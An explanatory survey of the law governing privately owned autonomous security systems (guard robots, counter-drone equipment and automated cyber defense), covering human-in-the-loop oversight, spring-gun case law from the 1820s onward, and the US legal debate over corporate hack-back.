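# Law and oversight of autonomous defensive and security systems owned by private companies

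## What these systems are and which laws apply to them

Autonomous security systems are machines and programs that guard people, buildings or computers and, once switched on, choose and carry out some actions without a person deciding on each one. Armies, police forces and private companies all use them. Among private companies, warehouse firms patrol their perimeters with robots, electricity companies buy anti-drone equipment, and businesses use software to make the first response to computer intrusions. A company that owns or runs such a system is its private operator, whether the company protects itself or sells protection to others.

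Private operators are subject to a mix of mostly older rules about trespass, aircraft, radio, computers, privacy and war, rather than a single body of law. The limits on what a company may let its system do can change completely when it points its equipment at something it does not own, even if its purpose is the same.

### Three families of system

Guard robots and camera networks watch a site and raise alarms. One example is DroneDog, a four-legged patrol robot from Asylon. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the warehousing and distribution company GXO Logistics first tried it with an operator walking behind and steering from a tablet. After a few months, GXO settled on two robots paired with a drone system, which patrol the perimeter and check doors, gates and other entrances. The robot has a thermal camera and software that classifies what the camera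 detects. People monitor the alarms, according to the trade magazine Supply & Demand Chain Executive.

Counter-drone systems detect, track, identify or stop drones. At a power plant, such a system might combine radar, cameras, microphones or radio receivers with a way to stop the drone. Lawyers call stopping a drone "mitigation". An operator can jam the drone's radio link, feed it false navigation signals, take over its controls, catch it in a net, or hit it with a projectile or a laser.

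Cyber-defense software responds to intrusions on a company's network. Microsoft sells one such function, automatic attack disruption, which acts as soon as it detects a human attacker on a device. It blocks traffic to and from the device and disconnects user accounts the attacker may be using. The customer's security staff can follow these actions on an incident page, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how they can release a device or re-enable an account afterwards.

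### What the machine decides and what a person decides

Engineers have graded automation since the 1970s. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later refined. In the refined model, a machine can take over each of four functions to a different degree: gathering information, interpreting it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In a security system, these are detecting, classifying, choosing a response and acting. DroneDog detects and classifies but leaves most of the rest to people, while Microsoft's software performs all four functions.

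A company that says it keeps a human involved may mean either of two arrangements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that builds, defends and tests software, distinguishes between them. With a person "in the loop", the machine prepares an action and waits until someone approves that action. With a person "on the loop", the machine acts by itself within limits that someone set beforehand, while a supervisor can veto or halt it and later checks a sample of what it did. The paper confines this second arrangement to actions that are reversible and limited in their consequences.

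The practical difference between approving a machine's action and being able to interrupt it is what happens when the person does nothing. A machine that needs approval won't act. The turrets of Ukraine's company air defense units, for example, find targets automatically but fire only when an operator confirms, according to ZN.UA's *Private Air Defense for Businesses*. If the person can only interrupt, the machine goes ahead, so a supervisor who is distracted, or who has two seconds to understand a situation the machine has already acted on, contributes very little.

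People who approve hundreds of correct alerts tend to stop reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats keeping users engaged, so that their approvals are meaningful, as an open design problem for systems with a human "approver". At the next level of autonomy, the human is an "observer" who can read activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

The vocabulary is also inconsistent. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which concerns the teams that watch company networks for attacks, uses "human-in-the-loop" for a level at which AI agents carry out defined tasks by themselves and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would call that "on the loop". A contract or product description that promises a human in the loop therefore does not establish whether the machine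 waits for that person before acting.

### Observing, blocking and acting on others

The law usually depends less on how much a system decides for itself than on what it does and to whom. A security system can observe, block access to its operator's own property or network, or act on a person or something that belongs to someone else. Even observing carries some legal risk, but in all three families of systems the risk rises sharply when a system begins to act on others.

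When the guard robot films, the main questions concern privacy: whom it records, how long the company keeps the footage and who sees it. If the robot triggers a lock on the warehouse gate to keep strangers out, the company is exercising an owner's ordinary right, but locking a person in may be false imprisonment. If the robot knocks an intruder down or pins him against a wall, the company faces claims of battery and perhaps a criminal charge, and the intruder's trespass will not necessarily excuse it.

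On a company network, the law changes just as sharply when software acts on computers outside the company. Software may monitor the company's own traffic, within the limits of privacy and employment law, and may cut an infected laptop off from everything else. If it then follows the attacker's connection back to a server elsewhere and deletes the stolen files there, it is engaging in hack-back, which means entering or disrupting someone else's computer without permission in response to an attack. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization, or to enter one without authorization and obtain information from it. The act has no general exception for victims. A company that wants to operate on criminals' computers abroad needs to do so for the government, as in the program under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities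 to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which requires written federal approval of each operation.

Drones are the hardest of the three cases, because even observing them can break the law. According to a joint advisory from four US agencies (FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS, 2020), radar, cameras and microphones, which pick up reflections or sound, raise few concerns under surveillance law, though a radar that tracks drones still needs a radio license. Using a receiver that picks up the signals between a drone and its pilot may violate the Pen/Trap Statute if it records identifying or routing data, and the Wiretap Act if it captures the content of the communication. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore tells site owners to consult a lawyer before they use any detection equipment.

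For a power plant, blocking means making the plant harder to damage. *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues, 2026) describes plans by Poland and the Baltic states for bunkers and anti-drone nets around critical parts of the electricity grid. Such structures may need building permits, but a fixed net over a transformer doesn't interfere with an aircraft unless the aircraft flies into it.

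The more serious offenses involve stopping a drone in flight. US law counts a drone as an aircraft, and it still belongs to someone else when it hovers over the company's land. Shooting it down may therefore violate the Aircraft Sabotage Act, and taking over its controls may violate the Aircraft Piracy Act. Hacking it may fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Federal law also bars most non-federal bodies from making, importing, selling or using jammers, and it forbids willful interference with authorized radio communications. Aircraft sabotage carries up to twenty years in prison, compared with at most five for illegal interception under the Wiretap Act and at most one for a violation of the Pen/Trap Statute.

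Even US nuclear plants, which must maintain well-trained, armed security forces, have no authority to shoot down drones, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025). Since 2024, they have had to report drones seen overhead to the commission, the aviation authority, the FBI and the local police. In its coverage of a Senate bill, CBS News reported that private owners of critical sites are responsible for protecting them but often have no legal power to stop a drone that threatens one.

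Consent explains much of the pattern. A company can authorize almost anything done to its own laptop, but it cannot consent for a stranger whose server, drone or body the system affects. Mistakes also harm different people. If security software wrongly isolates a company's device, the company loses some working hours until it releases the device. A drone brought down by mistake may have been flying lawfully, and it may hit people or property below.

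More autonomy does not automatically mean more legal risk. Microsoft's software acts without human approval, yet it raises few legal problems while it stays inside the customer's network. By contrast, a guard who thinks carefully and then switches on a drone jammer by hand may be committing a federal offense. Autonomy matters most when a system acts on others, because the operator may then have to justify a decision that no person made at the time.

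The three categories are a guide, not a substitute for reading the statutes. According to the 2020 advisory, US prohibitions depend on how each system works and how its owner uses it, not on broad labels such as "active" and "passive" or "detection" and "mitigation". Two drone detectors sold for the same purpose can therefore differ in whether they violate the wiretapping laws.

### The monopoly on force and its exceptions

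The rules on acting against others rest on an old idea about the state, whose best-known version comes from the sociologist Max Weber. In 1919 he defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He meant that people other than officials may use force, but only as far as the state allows.

States have always allowed some private use of force. A person under attack may use force in self-defense, typically if the threat is immediate and the force is necessary and proportionate. An owner may also use reasonable force to protect property, though the law generally allows much less force for this than for defending life. Many states also license private guards, but licensing mostly regulates who may do the job and what training they need. In many countries, a licensed guard has few or no powers beyond those of any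 other citizen and those the property owner can delegate, such as the right to ask someone to leave.

All of these exceptions assume that a person is present. A court hearing a self-defense plea asks what the defendant believed and whether that belief was reasonable. With an autonomous system, the only person whose judgment the court can examine may have made the relevant choice months earlier, while setting up the system, without knowing who would encounter it.

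States can also delegate part of their monopoly on force by statute, and several European governments have started to do so for defense against drones. As Rugamer and colleagues report, Poland lets designated security units working for infrastructure operators destroy, disable or take control of drones in restricted zones, and France passed a law in August 2026 that lets approved operators jam and shoot them down near designated sites. Austria's defense minister, Klaudia Tanner, justified similar plans by saying that the state could not protect every site on its own. Not every company wants this role, and the head of the Finnish grid operator Fingrid said that the authorities and the armed forces should remain responsible for such threats, according to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026). The French law still gives the state considerable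 control, since a state representative must approve a protection plan for each site and a separate permit must name the devices, the perimeter and any contractors.

### The bodies of law

Most of the law that applies to these systems comes from seven bodies of law, and several can apply to one event. For example, a company that jams a drone over a crowded street may face prosecution, action by the radio regulator and a claim from an injured pedestrian at the same time.

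| Body of law | What it governs here | Who usually enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Assault, computer intrusion, interception of communications, damage to aircraft | Prosecutors |
| Tort | Compensation for people whom the system injures or whose property it damages | The injured party, by suing |
| Aviation and radio law | Safety of aircraft, including drones; use of radar and jammers | Aviation and radio regulators |
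| Data protection | Collection, storage and sharing of images and other personal data | Data protection authorities and the people recorded |
| Guard licensing | Who may sell security services, and with what vetting and training | Licensing bodies |
| Law of armed conflict | In war only: what and whom a party may attack, and when civilians lose protection | Military and criminal courts |
| State responsibility | When a company's act counts as the act of a state, or puts a state in breach of its duties | Other states |

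Legislators wrote almost none of the applicable laws with privately owned autonomous systems in mind. The European Union's AI Act comes closer than most because it regulates certain uses of AI, including facial recognition, by companies as well as public bodies. Elsewhere, courts and regulators have to extend older rules to cover these systems. Aircraft sabotage laws date from a time when aircraft had people aboard, and guard licensing rules were written for human guards.

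International standards for the security industry have the same problem. In *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies*, Bernard argues that their drafters focused on physical violence and coercion and did not address the risks of newer technology. Bernard, a former adviser to the association behind the industry's code of conduct, notes that most security companies buy their technology rather than make it. He proposes requiring them to review whether a new tool is legal before they deploy it, much as states must review new weapons.

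Even very recent proposals focus on who may act. The U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026) would let private owners of high-risk sites stop drones despite six federal criminal laws, including those on aircraft sabotage, aircraft piracy and wiretapping. Only people the government has trained and certified could do this, and only with equipment from an approved list. The bill has no rule on how much of the decision they may leave to the equipment.

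## Automatic weapons guarding property: from spring guns to armed machines

Long before guard robots were sold, courts had to deal with the spring gun, a loaded gun that fired at anyone who walked into a wire attached to its trigger. English landowners hid these guns in their woods to protect pheasants and hares from poachers, and in the 1820s judges had to decide whether a wounded trespasser could sue.

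### The English cases and the ban of 1827

In Ilott v Wilkes (1820), a man gathering nuts in a private wood stepped on a wire that set off a spring gun, and he was badly hurt. The owner had hidden nine or ten of these guns there, and the man knew about them. The Court of King's Bench found for the owner, although the judges admitted that he could not lawfully have shot the man in person for picking nuts. Justice Holroyd reasoned that a trespasser who knew about the guns had fired the shot himself. Justice Best thought severe measures were necessary when an owner was absent, and feared that gentlemen who could not preserve their game would stop living in the countryside.

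*Bird v Holbrook*, decided in 1828, reached the opposite result. The defendant grew expensive tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun there without warning. It shot a man who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl. Best, by then chief justice, had also sat in the earlier case. According to *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926), he took the lack of notice as a sign that the owner wanted to injure trespassers rather than deter them. Justice Burrough stated a broader principle, that nobody may do indirectly what the law forbids him to do directly.

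American judges tended to dismiss Holroyd's theory. In *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), a Connecticut Supreme Court case about poisoned fowls, Justice Sherman pointed out that the owner intends the shot when he stretches the wire, which the trespasser hopes to miss. He wrote that a spring gun kills "without the interposition of any intelligent being" and is as likely to kill a "poor insane wanderer" as a poacher.

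Parliament had banned most spring guns by the time the court decided the tulip case, which arose from a shooting before the ban. The bill's sponsor, Charles Tennyson, asked the Commons whether it would be better to give the power to shoot to a being with "powers of discrimination" than to "undistinguishing engines", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The home secretary, Robert Peel, believed that the guns seldom hit poachers and that most victims were gamekeepers or wholly innocent people. Another member, Charles Barclay, set spring guns himself. The first person to trip one was his own under-keeper, who was chasing a woodcock and lay on the ground expecting to die. He was unhurt because Barclay had secretly had the shot removed.

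Opponents replied that fear of the guns prevented crime and pitched battles between keepers and poachers. One of them, in Hansard's *spring guns bill*, argued that the guns deterred theft equally well whether they hit an innocent man or a guilty one.

The House of Lords added an exception for the inside of houses. Lord Lansdowne reasoned that a householder could lawfully repel a violent entry himself and would tell his family where the guns were. Lord Suffield objected that it would be murder to shoot a burglar who was standing in the drawing room ready to surrender. He also asked about sleepwalkers and reminded the peers how often their alarm bells went off by accident. Suffield lost by 39 votes to 17, according to Hansard. The Commons then limited the exception to the hours between sunset and sunrise and refused, by 40 votes to 23 according to Hansard, to extend it to gardens behind seven-foot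 walls.

The ban is now in section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, which covers spring guns, man-traps and any "other engine" calculated to kill or cause grievous bodily harm. Courts have considered what counts as an engine twice in modern times. In 1963 an appeal court quashed the conviction of a man who had wired a window to give his wife an electric shock, holding that the wires were not a mechanical contrivance. In the Court of Appeal's *Cockburn, R v* (2008), the device was a steel plate with about twenty long nails, which swung down when anyone opened a shed door and hit an army officer. The judges upheld the conviction and refused to read "engine" narrowly. A motorized gun turret would very probably count as an engine, whatever sensor triggered it.

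### The American rule

Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant, broke into a boarded-up Iowa farmhouse in 1967 to steal old bottles and fruit jars. The owners, Edward and Bertha Briney, lived several miles away and had suffered ten years of break-ins. They had tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door. Edward Briney first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at his wife's suggestion. The blast tore away part of Katko's shinbone, and he spent 40 days in hospital.

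A jury awarded Katko $20,000 for his injuries and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971) upheld the award even though Katko was a thief. The court left open whether punitive damages are proper in such a case, because the Brineys had not raised the point at trial. Justice Larson dissented, partly because he thought the jury should have decided whether the couple meant to injure an intruder or only to scare one. Iowa later made it a crime to set a spring gun "in any place" if it can cause serious injury. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) has no exception for homes.

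The general American rule is that a device may be used to inflict deadly force only where its owner, if present, could lawfully have used that force himself. The rule is in section 85 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute. A comment on the section adds that the intruder must actually have been dangerous. A homeowner who shoots a drunk neighbor he reasonably mistakes for an armed burglar may be excused, but he is liable if his device shoots the neighbor in the same circumstances.

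In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California refused to apply even this rule in criminal cases. Don Ceballos had rigged a pistol to his garage door after a theft, and while he was out it shot a 16-year-old boy in the face. The boy and a friend had come looking for something to steal, and neither carried a gun or knife. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. He argued that he could lawfully have shot the boy himself had he been at home. The court answered that criminal guilt should not depend on who opens a door. Ceballos would have lost under the civil rule too, because nobody else was on the premises and so the burglary threatened nobody's life.

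The judges objected to these devices because human life is worth more than property, and because a deadly device is "without mercy or discretion" and so endangers children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. In a Virginia case that the Supreme Court of Iowa cited, a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop.

American law has never been uniform on how much force an owner may use to protect property. When Bohlen and Burns surveyed it in 1926, most decisions still excused an owner whose spring gun shot a burglar, even in an empty building, if the break-in was a felony. They thought this was wrong because calling a theft a felony does not make it a threat to life. Texas still allows an owner to use deadly force to protect property in some circumstances, but its penal code allows a device for that purpose only if it is not designed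 to cause death or serious injury, or known to carry a substantial risk of doing so.

### If the machine could tell people apart

A spring gun fires when something pulls its wire, but a camera with recognition software can, at least sometimes, distinguish a child from an adult or a firefighter from a man with a rifle. Because of this difference, Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, reexamined the Iowa case to ask what it means for security robots.

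Better recognition would not have helped the Brineys. A perfect machine would have identified Katko as an unarmed man stealing jars from an empty house, and the law gave them no right to shoot such a man. Ceballos would have been worse off, since his device would have identified its target as a boy. Improved machines weaken the objection that the device is blind, but not the objection that life outweighs property. Recognition can therefore help to justify deadly force only where a life is already at risk, as in an occupied house at night or a school with a gunman inside.

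There is a serious case for allowing it in those places. Bohlen and Burns noted that a device could not tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose the right amount of force, or give a warning at the time. A modern machine can attempt all three. It can speak, wait, and try a bright light before using more force. It also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a frightened guard might shoot. Bohlen and Burns saw room for a further argument about occupied homes. The law generally excuses a householder who fires carefully at a murderous attacker and hits a stranger who suddenly appears, so perhaps it should also excuse someone who sets a device only at hours when innocent callers are very unlikely. They found no court that had accepted this argument.

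The most practical objection is the error rate. A device that wrongly classified one harmless person in a thousand as a deadly threat would be doing well for a recognition system working in the dark. But if 10,000 people pass it in a year and two of them are dangerous, it will shoot about ten harmless people and at most two dangerous ones. Section 85 would make the owner liable to all ten harmless people. Peel made much the same complaint about poachers and gamekeepers.

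Programming a machine to recognize surrender is harder than programming it to identify an attacker. The right to use deadly force lasts only as long as the threat, so the machine must detect when an attacker drops his knife, faints or turns to run. Developers can train software to recognize raised hands, but it will do worse with a wounded man who can't raise them or someone who doesn't understand the recorded warning.

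A plea of self-defense also usually fails unless the defender himself feared for his life. In State v. Green (1921), South Carolina's highest court recognized that the owner of a spring gun could not meet this requirement, because he was not there to form a belief about the danger. Bohlen and Burns explained that the requirement protects innocent people who look suspicious, since a person on the spot may realize they have done nothing wrong.

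The last of the three objections is the least durable, because lawmakers have already found a way around it for milder devices. Under the Texas code, the test is whether using the device was reasonable in the circumstances as the owner reasonably believed them to be when he installed it. A legislature could write a similar rule for deadly machines. The objections about error and surrender would remain, because they concern what happens to the person in front of the gun.

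### Armed and disabling machines on sale

Courts are much more willing to allow devices that hurt without maiming. Barbed wire and broken glass on a wall injure harmless trespassers too, but courts accept them because the injuries are usually slight and people expect such barriers. For unusual devices, Bohlen and Burns suggested that an owner should not be liable to intruders if the likely injury is not serious and is proportionate to the property at stake, and if he has warned the people likely to enter.

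In 2024 the Slovenian company OZ-IT advertised PaintCam Eve, a home security camera that recognizes faces, warns strangers to leave and can fire paintballs or tear gas pellets at them. A paintball can blind someone it hits in the eye, so a machine described as non-lethal may still threaten serious injury. In the same year the American company Throwflame began selling Thermonator, a remote-controlled robot dog with a flamethrower on its back, for $9,420. It marketed the robot for tasks such as clearing snow and controlling wildfires, rather than for guarding property.

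Companies have made their most ambitious offers to schools. In 2022 Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced plans for a drone that could stun a school shooter. Nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, now sells schools a service that uses small drones stored in boxes inside the building. When someone raises the alarm, pilots at a distant control center fly the drones at the gunman to distract him, spray him with a pepper irritant or ram him. Florida's legislature funded a trial in 2025. The old cases are most favorable to a defensive machine in this situation, because it protects children's lives rather than property.

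Few statutes specifically address weapons on robots, and most of those concern drones. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, with fines of up to $25,000. But the agency does not regulate flights inside buildings. Wisconsin makes it a felony to operate a weaponized drone and exempts only the military.

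Ground robots have drawn less legislation. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other manufacturers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, and a Massachusetts bill introduced the following year proposed a ban on making, selling or using armed robots, with exceptions that included military contractors. Elsewhere, prosecutors may have to rely on laws written for traps. The California game law that the Supreme Court of California mentioned in the Ceballos case defines a trap gun by contact with a string or other contrivance, so it may not cover a gun that fires without contact when a camera detects movement. Iowa's law is easier to apply to such a gun because it covers any trap "intended to be sprung by a person".

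### A person at the controls

Part of the legal analysis changes when a remote operator decides on each shot. The law has long allowed an owner to act through a human deputy, and Bohlen and Burns noted that the owner is not liable if the deputy honestly but mistakenly believes that deadly force is needed to stop a burglar. A drone pilot watching live video can form that belief, and can also see a person surrender if the camera shows it.

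A remote operator gains no new right to protect property. If he shoots a thief in an empty warehouse from 500 miles away, he is in the same position as Ceballos. He cannot claim that he feared for his own life, so he has to show that he was defending someone else. The company turrets in Ukraine that wait for an operator's confirmation set no precedent for peacetime because they operate under wartime rules.

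A supervisor who can only stop the machine makes no decision before it fires, so the owner still has nobody whose belief could justify the shot. Yet the supervisor may share the blame for it. Even Holroyd, in the case most favorable to spring guns, accepted that an owner who saw a trespasser coming and failed to do all he could to prevent the injury might be treated as having caused it himself. A supervisor with a live picture and a stop button has the same opportunity to see the trespasser and prevent the injury.

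## The ban on hacking back and the attempts to lift it

A company that hacks back breaks into a computer that belongs to someone else, often in another country, whereas the landowners of the 1820s kept their spring guns on their own land. Most legal systems treat the company much as they treat the original intruder. American lawmakers and security specialists have argued for more than a decade about whether victims should have more freedom to respond, but so far Congress has not granted it.

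### Access without authorization

The first federal computer crime law, passed in 1984, protected classified information, financial records and government computers. According to a U.S. Department of Justice manual, Congress put these offenses in a single new statute instead of amending older criminal laws to cover computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 expanded that statute, which now covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

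The two offenses that matter most to a company that wants to strike back are unauthorized access and intentional damage. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so deleting a single file can qualify. The act also covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications.

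Unauthorized access alone carries up to a year in prison for a first offense. The maximum rises to five years if the intruder acted for commercial advantage or obtained information worth more than $5,000, and a company recovering its own trade secrets could easily meet both conditions. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if, for example, it causes $5,000 of losses in a year, interferes with someone's medical care or affects ten or more computers. Injured parties may also sue.

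The offense depends on whether someone entitled to control the computer authorized the access, and being attacked does not give a company that authorization. The act exempts only lawfully authorized work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Three lawyers, Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), write in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* that no court has decided whether the exemption covers a company that the government hires. They think it is unlikely to cover a company acting independently.

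The Justice Department has read the act the same way. Its 2015 guidance told victims not to access, damage or impair any system that appeared to be involved in an attack, because this was likely illegal "regardless of motive", as Mondaq's *Department Of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance On Cyber Incidents* reported. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the department's Criminal Division, called such conduct "generally unlawful" on a plain reading of the act, even for companies that only wanted to retrieve or delete their stolen data, according to JD Supra's *Should We Hack Back?*. A defendant could still try a general defense such as necessity, but would have to explain why disconnecting its own machines was not enough.

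Many other countries have similar laws because of the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe cybercrime treaty opened for signature in 2001. It requires each party to criminalize intentional access to any part of a computer system "without right". A party may narrow the offense, for instance to intrusions that get past a security measure. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

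The Convention on Cybercrime does not clearly prevent a country from giving victims a legal defense for hacking back. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the words "without right" leave room for consent, self-defense and necessity, and each party decides how to apply them. But other countries need not honor a defense that one country creates. If Congress legalized hacking back, an American company that entered a server in Germany could still be prosecuted there. It might also be prosecuted by a US state, since most states have their own hacking laws, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

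### From blocking to retrieving stolen files

A company has the most freedom on its own network, where it can block intruders and record their activity. In its 2015 guidance, the Justice Department said that using monitoring devices to record communications during an attack is typically lawful, but it advised companies to consult a lawyer first.

The company can also deceive intruders. A honeypot is a decoy computer that contains nothing of value, so anyone who explores it is probably an attacker. A tarpit answers an intruder's requests very slowly to waste their time, and a sinkhole diverts malicious traffic to a server where defenders can study it. All three are lawful as long as they run on the company's own equipment. But taking over an internet address that criminals use elsewhere normally requires a court order or the cooperation of whoever administers the address.

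The legality of beacons is more doubtful. A beacon is code hidden in a file that reports the file's location after someone steals it. The company places the beacon on its own network, but the code runs on the thief's computer and sends information back without the thief's permission. Supporters argue that the thief consented by taking the file, but that argument fails if the thief stored it on a hijacked machine, because the machine's owner did not take the file.

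John Carlin, a lawyer who chairs a national security practice, put beacons in a "grayer area" in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* (2026). He distinguished a beacon that only reports its location from one that causes damage, which looks more like traditional hack-back. The same distinction applies to decoy files that trigger encryption when stolen. A file that scrambles only its own contents affects nobody else's data, but if it scrambled the thief's whole disk, the company would be causing the kind of damage the 1986 act forbids.

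A company may legally recover its data from a third party's server only with permission. Suppose a company discovers its customer files on a dentist's web server that attackers have hijacked. If the dentist agrees, the company may log in, copy the evidence and delete the files. If the dentist doesn't answer, the company has no right to log in, even if it owns the files and found a working password in the attackers' malware.

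### The 2015 act on defensive measures

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made part of this practice an express right. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows a private company, regardless of any other law, to run a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on another organization's systems with written consent.

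The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a "defensive measure" as any action, device, technique or other measure, applied to an information system or the information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes any measure that destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to or substantially harms a system or information, unless that system or information belongs to the company using the measure or to someone who has consented.

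The definition does not require a human decision, so software that acts by itself can qualify as easily as a measure that an employee starts by hand. The word "substantially" also allows some minor side effects, such as a block that slows down an outsider's service. The definition makes no such allowance for unauthorized access, so the act does not authorize a company to retrieve files from the dentist's server without permission.

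The 2015 act is in force under a stopgap that lasts until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The act had expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12 for less than three months, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. President Trump signed another renewal on February 3, 2026, which lasted until September and applied retroactively to the gap, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

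The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Starks reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) that 35 business groups had asked Congress to adopt the House's extension, arguing that defenders need to share information quickly because AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses at machine speed. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure to restrict speech online, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

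If the act lapsed, hacking back would still be illegal, and companies could still block attacks on their own networks. Companies would mainly lose legal protection, including against antitrust claims, when they share information about threats. They would also lose the act's override of other laws, such as wiretapping rules that might apply to monitoring. Michael Daniel, who heads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change so far, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

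### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills

In October 2017 Representatives Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona Democrat, proposed to give victims a defense. The U.S. Congress' *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017) would have amended the 1986 act for a two-year trial period. Graves and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, reintroduced the bill in June 2019 as the U.S. Congress' *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), with the same rules.

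The bill defined a "defender" as a person or organization that had suffered a persistent unauthorized intrusion into its computer. A defender could act itself or direct someone else to act, so it could have hired a security firm. According to the bill's opening findings, only "qualified defenders" with great confidence in their identification of the attacker should use these techniques, but the operative clauses set no qualification or standard of proof.

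Before acting, the defender had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for it to acknowledge the notice. The notice had to describe the breach, the intended target, and how the defender would preserve evidence and avoid damaging other people's computers. The FBI did not have to approve the plan, although a defender could ask for a voluntary review. These steps would have ruled out most automatic responses. A defender whose software strikes back within seconds could not first name the target and wait for the FBI to reply, unless the bureau were willing to accept a general notice in advance.

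Once the notice was acknowledged, the defender could enter the attacker's computer to gather information, but only to identify the attacker for the authorities, disrupt continuing activity against the defender's own network, or study the attacker's behavior to improve defenses. The wording covered access "to gather information in order to" disrupt an attack, which may not include switching off the attacking program.

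The bill treated beacons more generously, exempting them from the 1986 act entirely if the code started on the defender's computer and an intruder copied or removed it. The exemption did not cover beacons that destroyed data, impaired the essential functions of the attacker's system or intentionally created a back door into it. Graves added this exemption and the FBI notice after feedback on an earlier draft, according to the security company Pindrop.

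The limits on other measures were much longer:

- The defender could not intentionally destroy information that belonged to someone else, recklessly cause physical injury or financial loss, or endanger public health or safety.
- It could not intentionally gain intrusive or remote access to an intermediary's computer, or do more there than the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack.
- It could not intentionally cause lasting and damaging disruption to anyone's internet connection.
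- It could not affect computers holding national security information or certain government computers.

The 2017 bill barred companies from destroying other people's information, which implied that a victim could destroy its own. i360Gov's *House bill would allow companies to hack back with limits* accordingly described the bill as letting companies go outside their own networks to retrieve or destroy stolen files. But the bill's limits on intermediaries would have kept companies out of many of the servers where thieves store them.

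The bill might not have protected the innocent owner of a machine that an attacker had hijacked completely, because it defined an intermediary computer as one that was not under the attacker's ownership or "primary control". The bill also had no rule for a defender who made an honest and reasonable mistake about whose machine it was entering.

The bill would have given defenders who fully complied with it only a defense to prosecution under the 1986 act. People whose computers they entered could still have sued, and state and foreign prosecutors could still have brought charges. The bill's findings said that defenders should take extreme caution to avoid breaking another country's law.

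Neither bill reached a vote. Congress took no action on the first, and Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019) predicted that the second would probably fail too. The second had 17 cosponsors, up from nine for the first, but none of its backers sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which had to consider it. The bill went to a subcommittee two weeks after its introduction and advanced no further, according to LegiScan's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019). Cooper and colleagues also recall skepticism from officials at the Justice Department and the National Security Agency, who would have had to work alongside private hackers.

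### The case for letting victims act

Supporters first argue that the police are too weak to deter hackers. The 2017 bill's findings attributed low deterrence to slow investigations and noted that the Justice Department had prosecuted only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015. The U.S. Congress text of 2019 listed only slightly more, 165 cases in 2017. According to Lemos in *U.S. Lawmakers File Bill to Enable Businesses to Pursue Cyber Criminals*, Sinema cited the recent breach at the credit bureau Equifax. Graves said that technology had "outpaced public policy" and that companies should feel able to take a more active part in their own defense, as The Washington Times (2019) reported.

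The numbers are embarrassing, but they are a better argument for hiring investigators than for allowing hack-back. A company that enters a criminal's server cannot arrest anyone. It may give the FBI a name, which would help, but it may also alert a suspect the FBI is already watching. Several security leaders warned Bloomberg Government in 2026 that hacking back could disrupt investigations.

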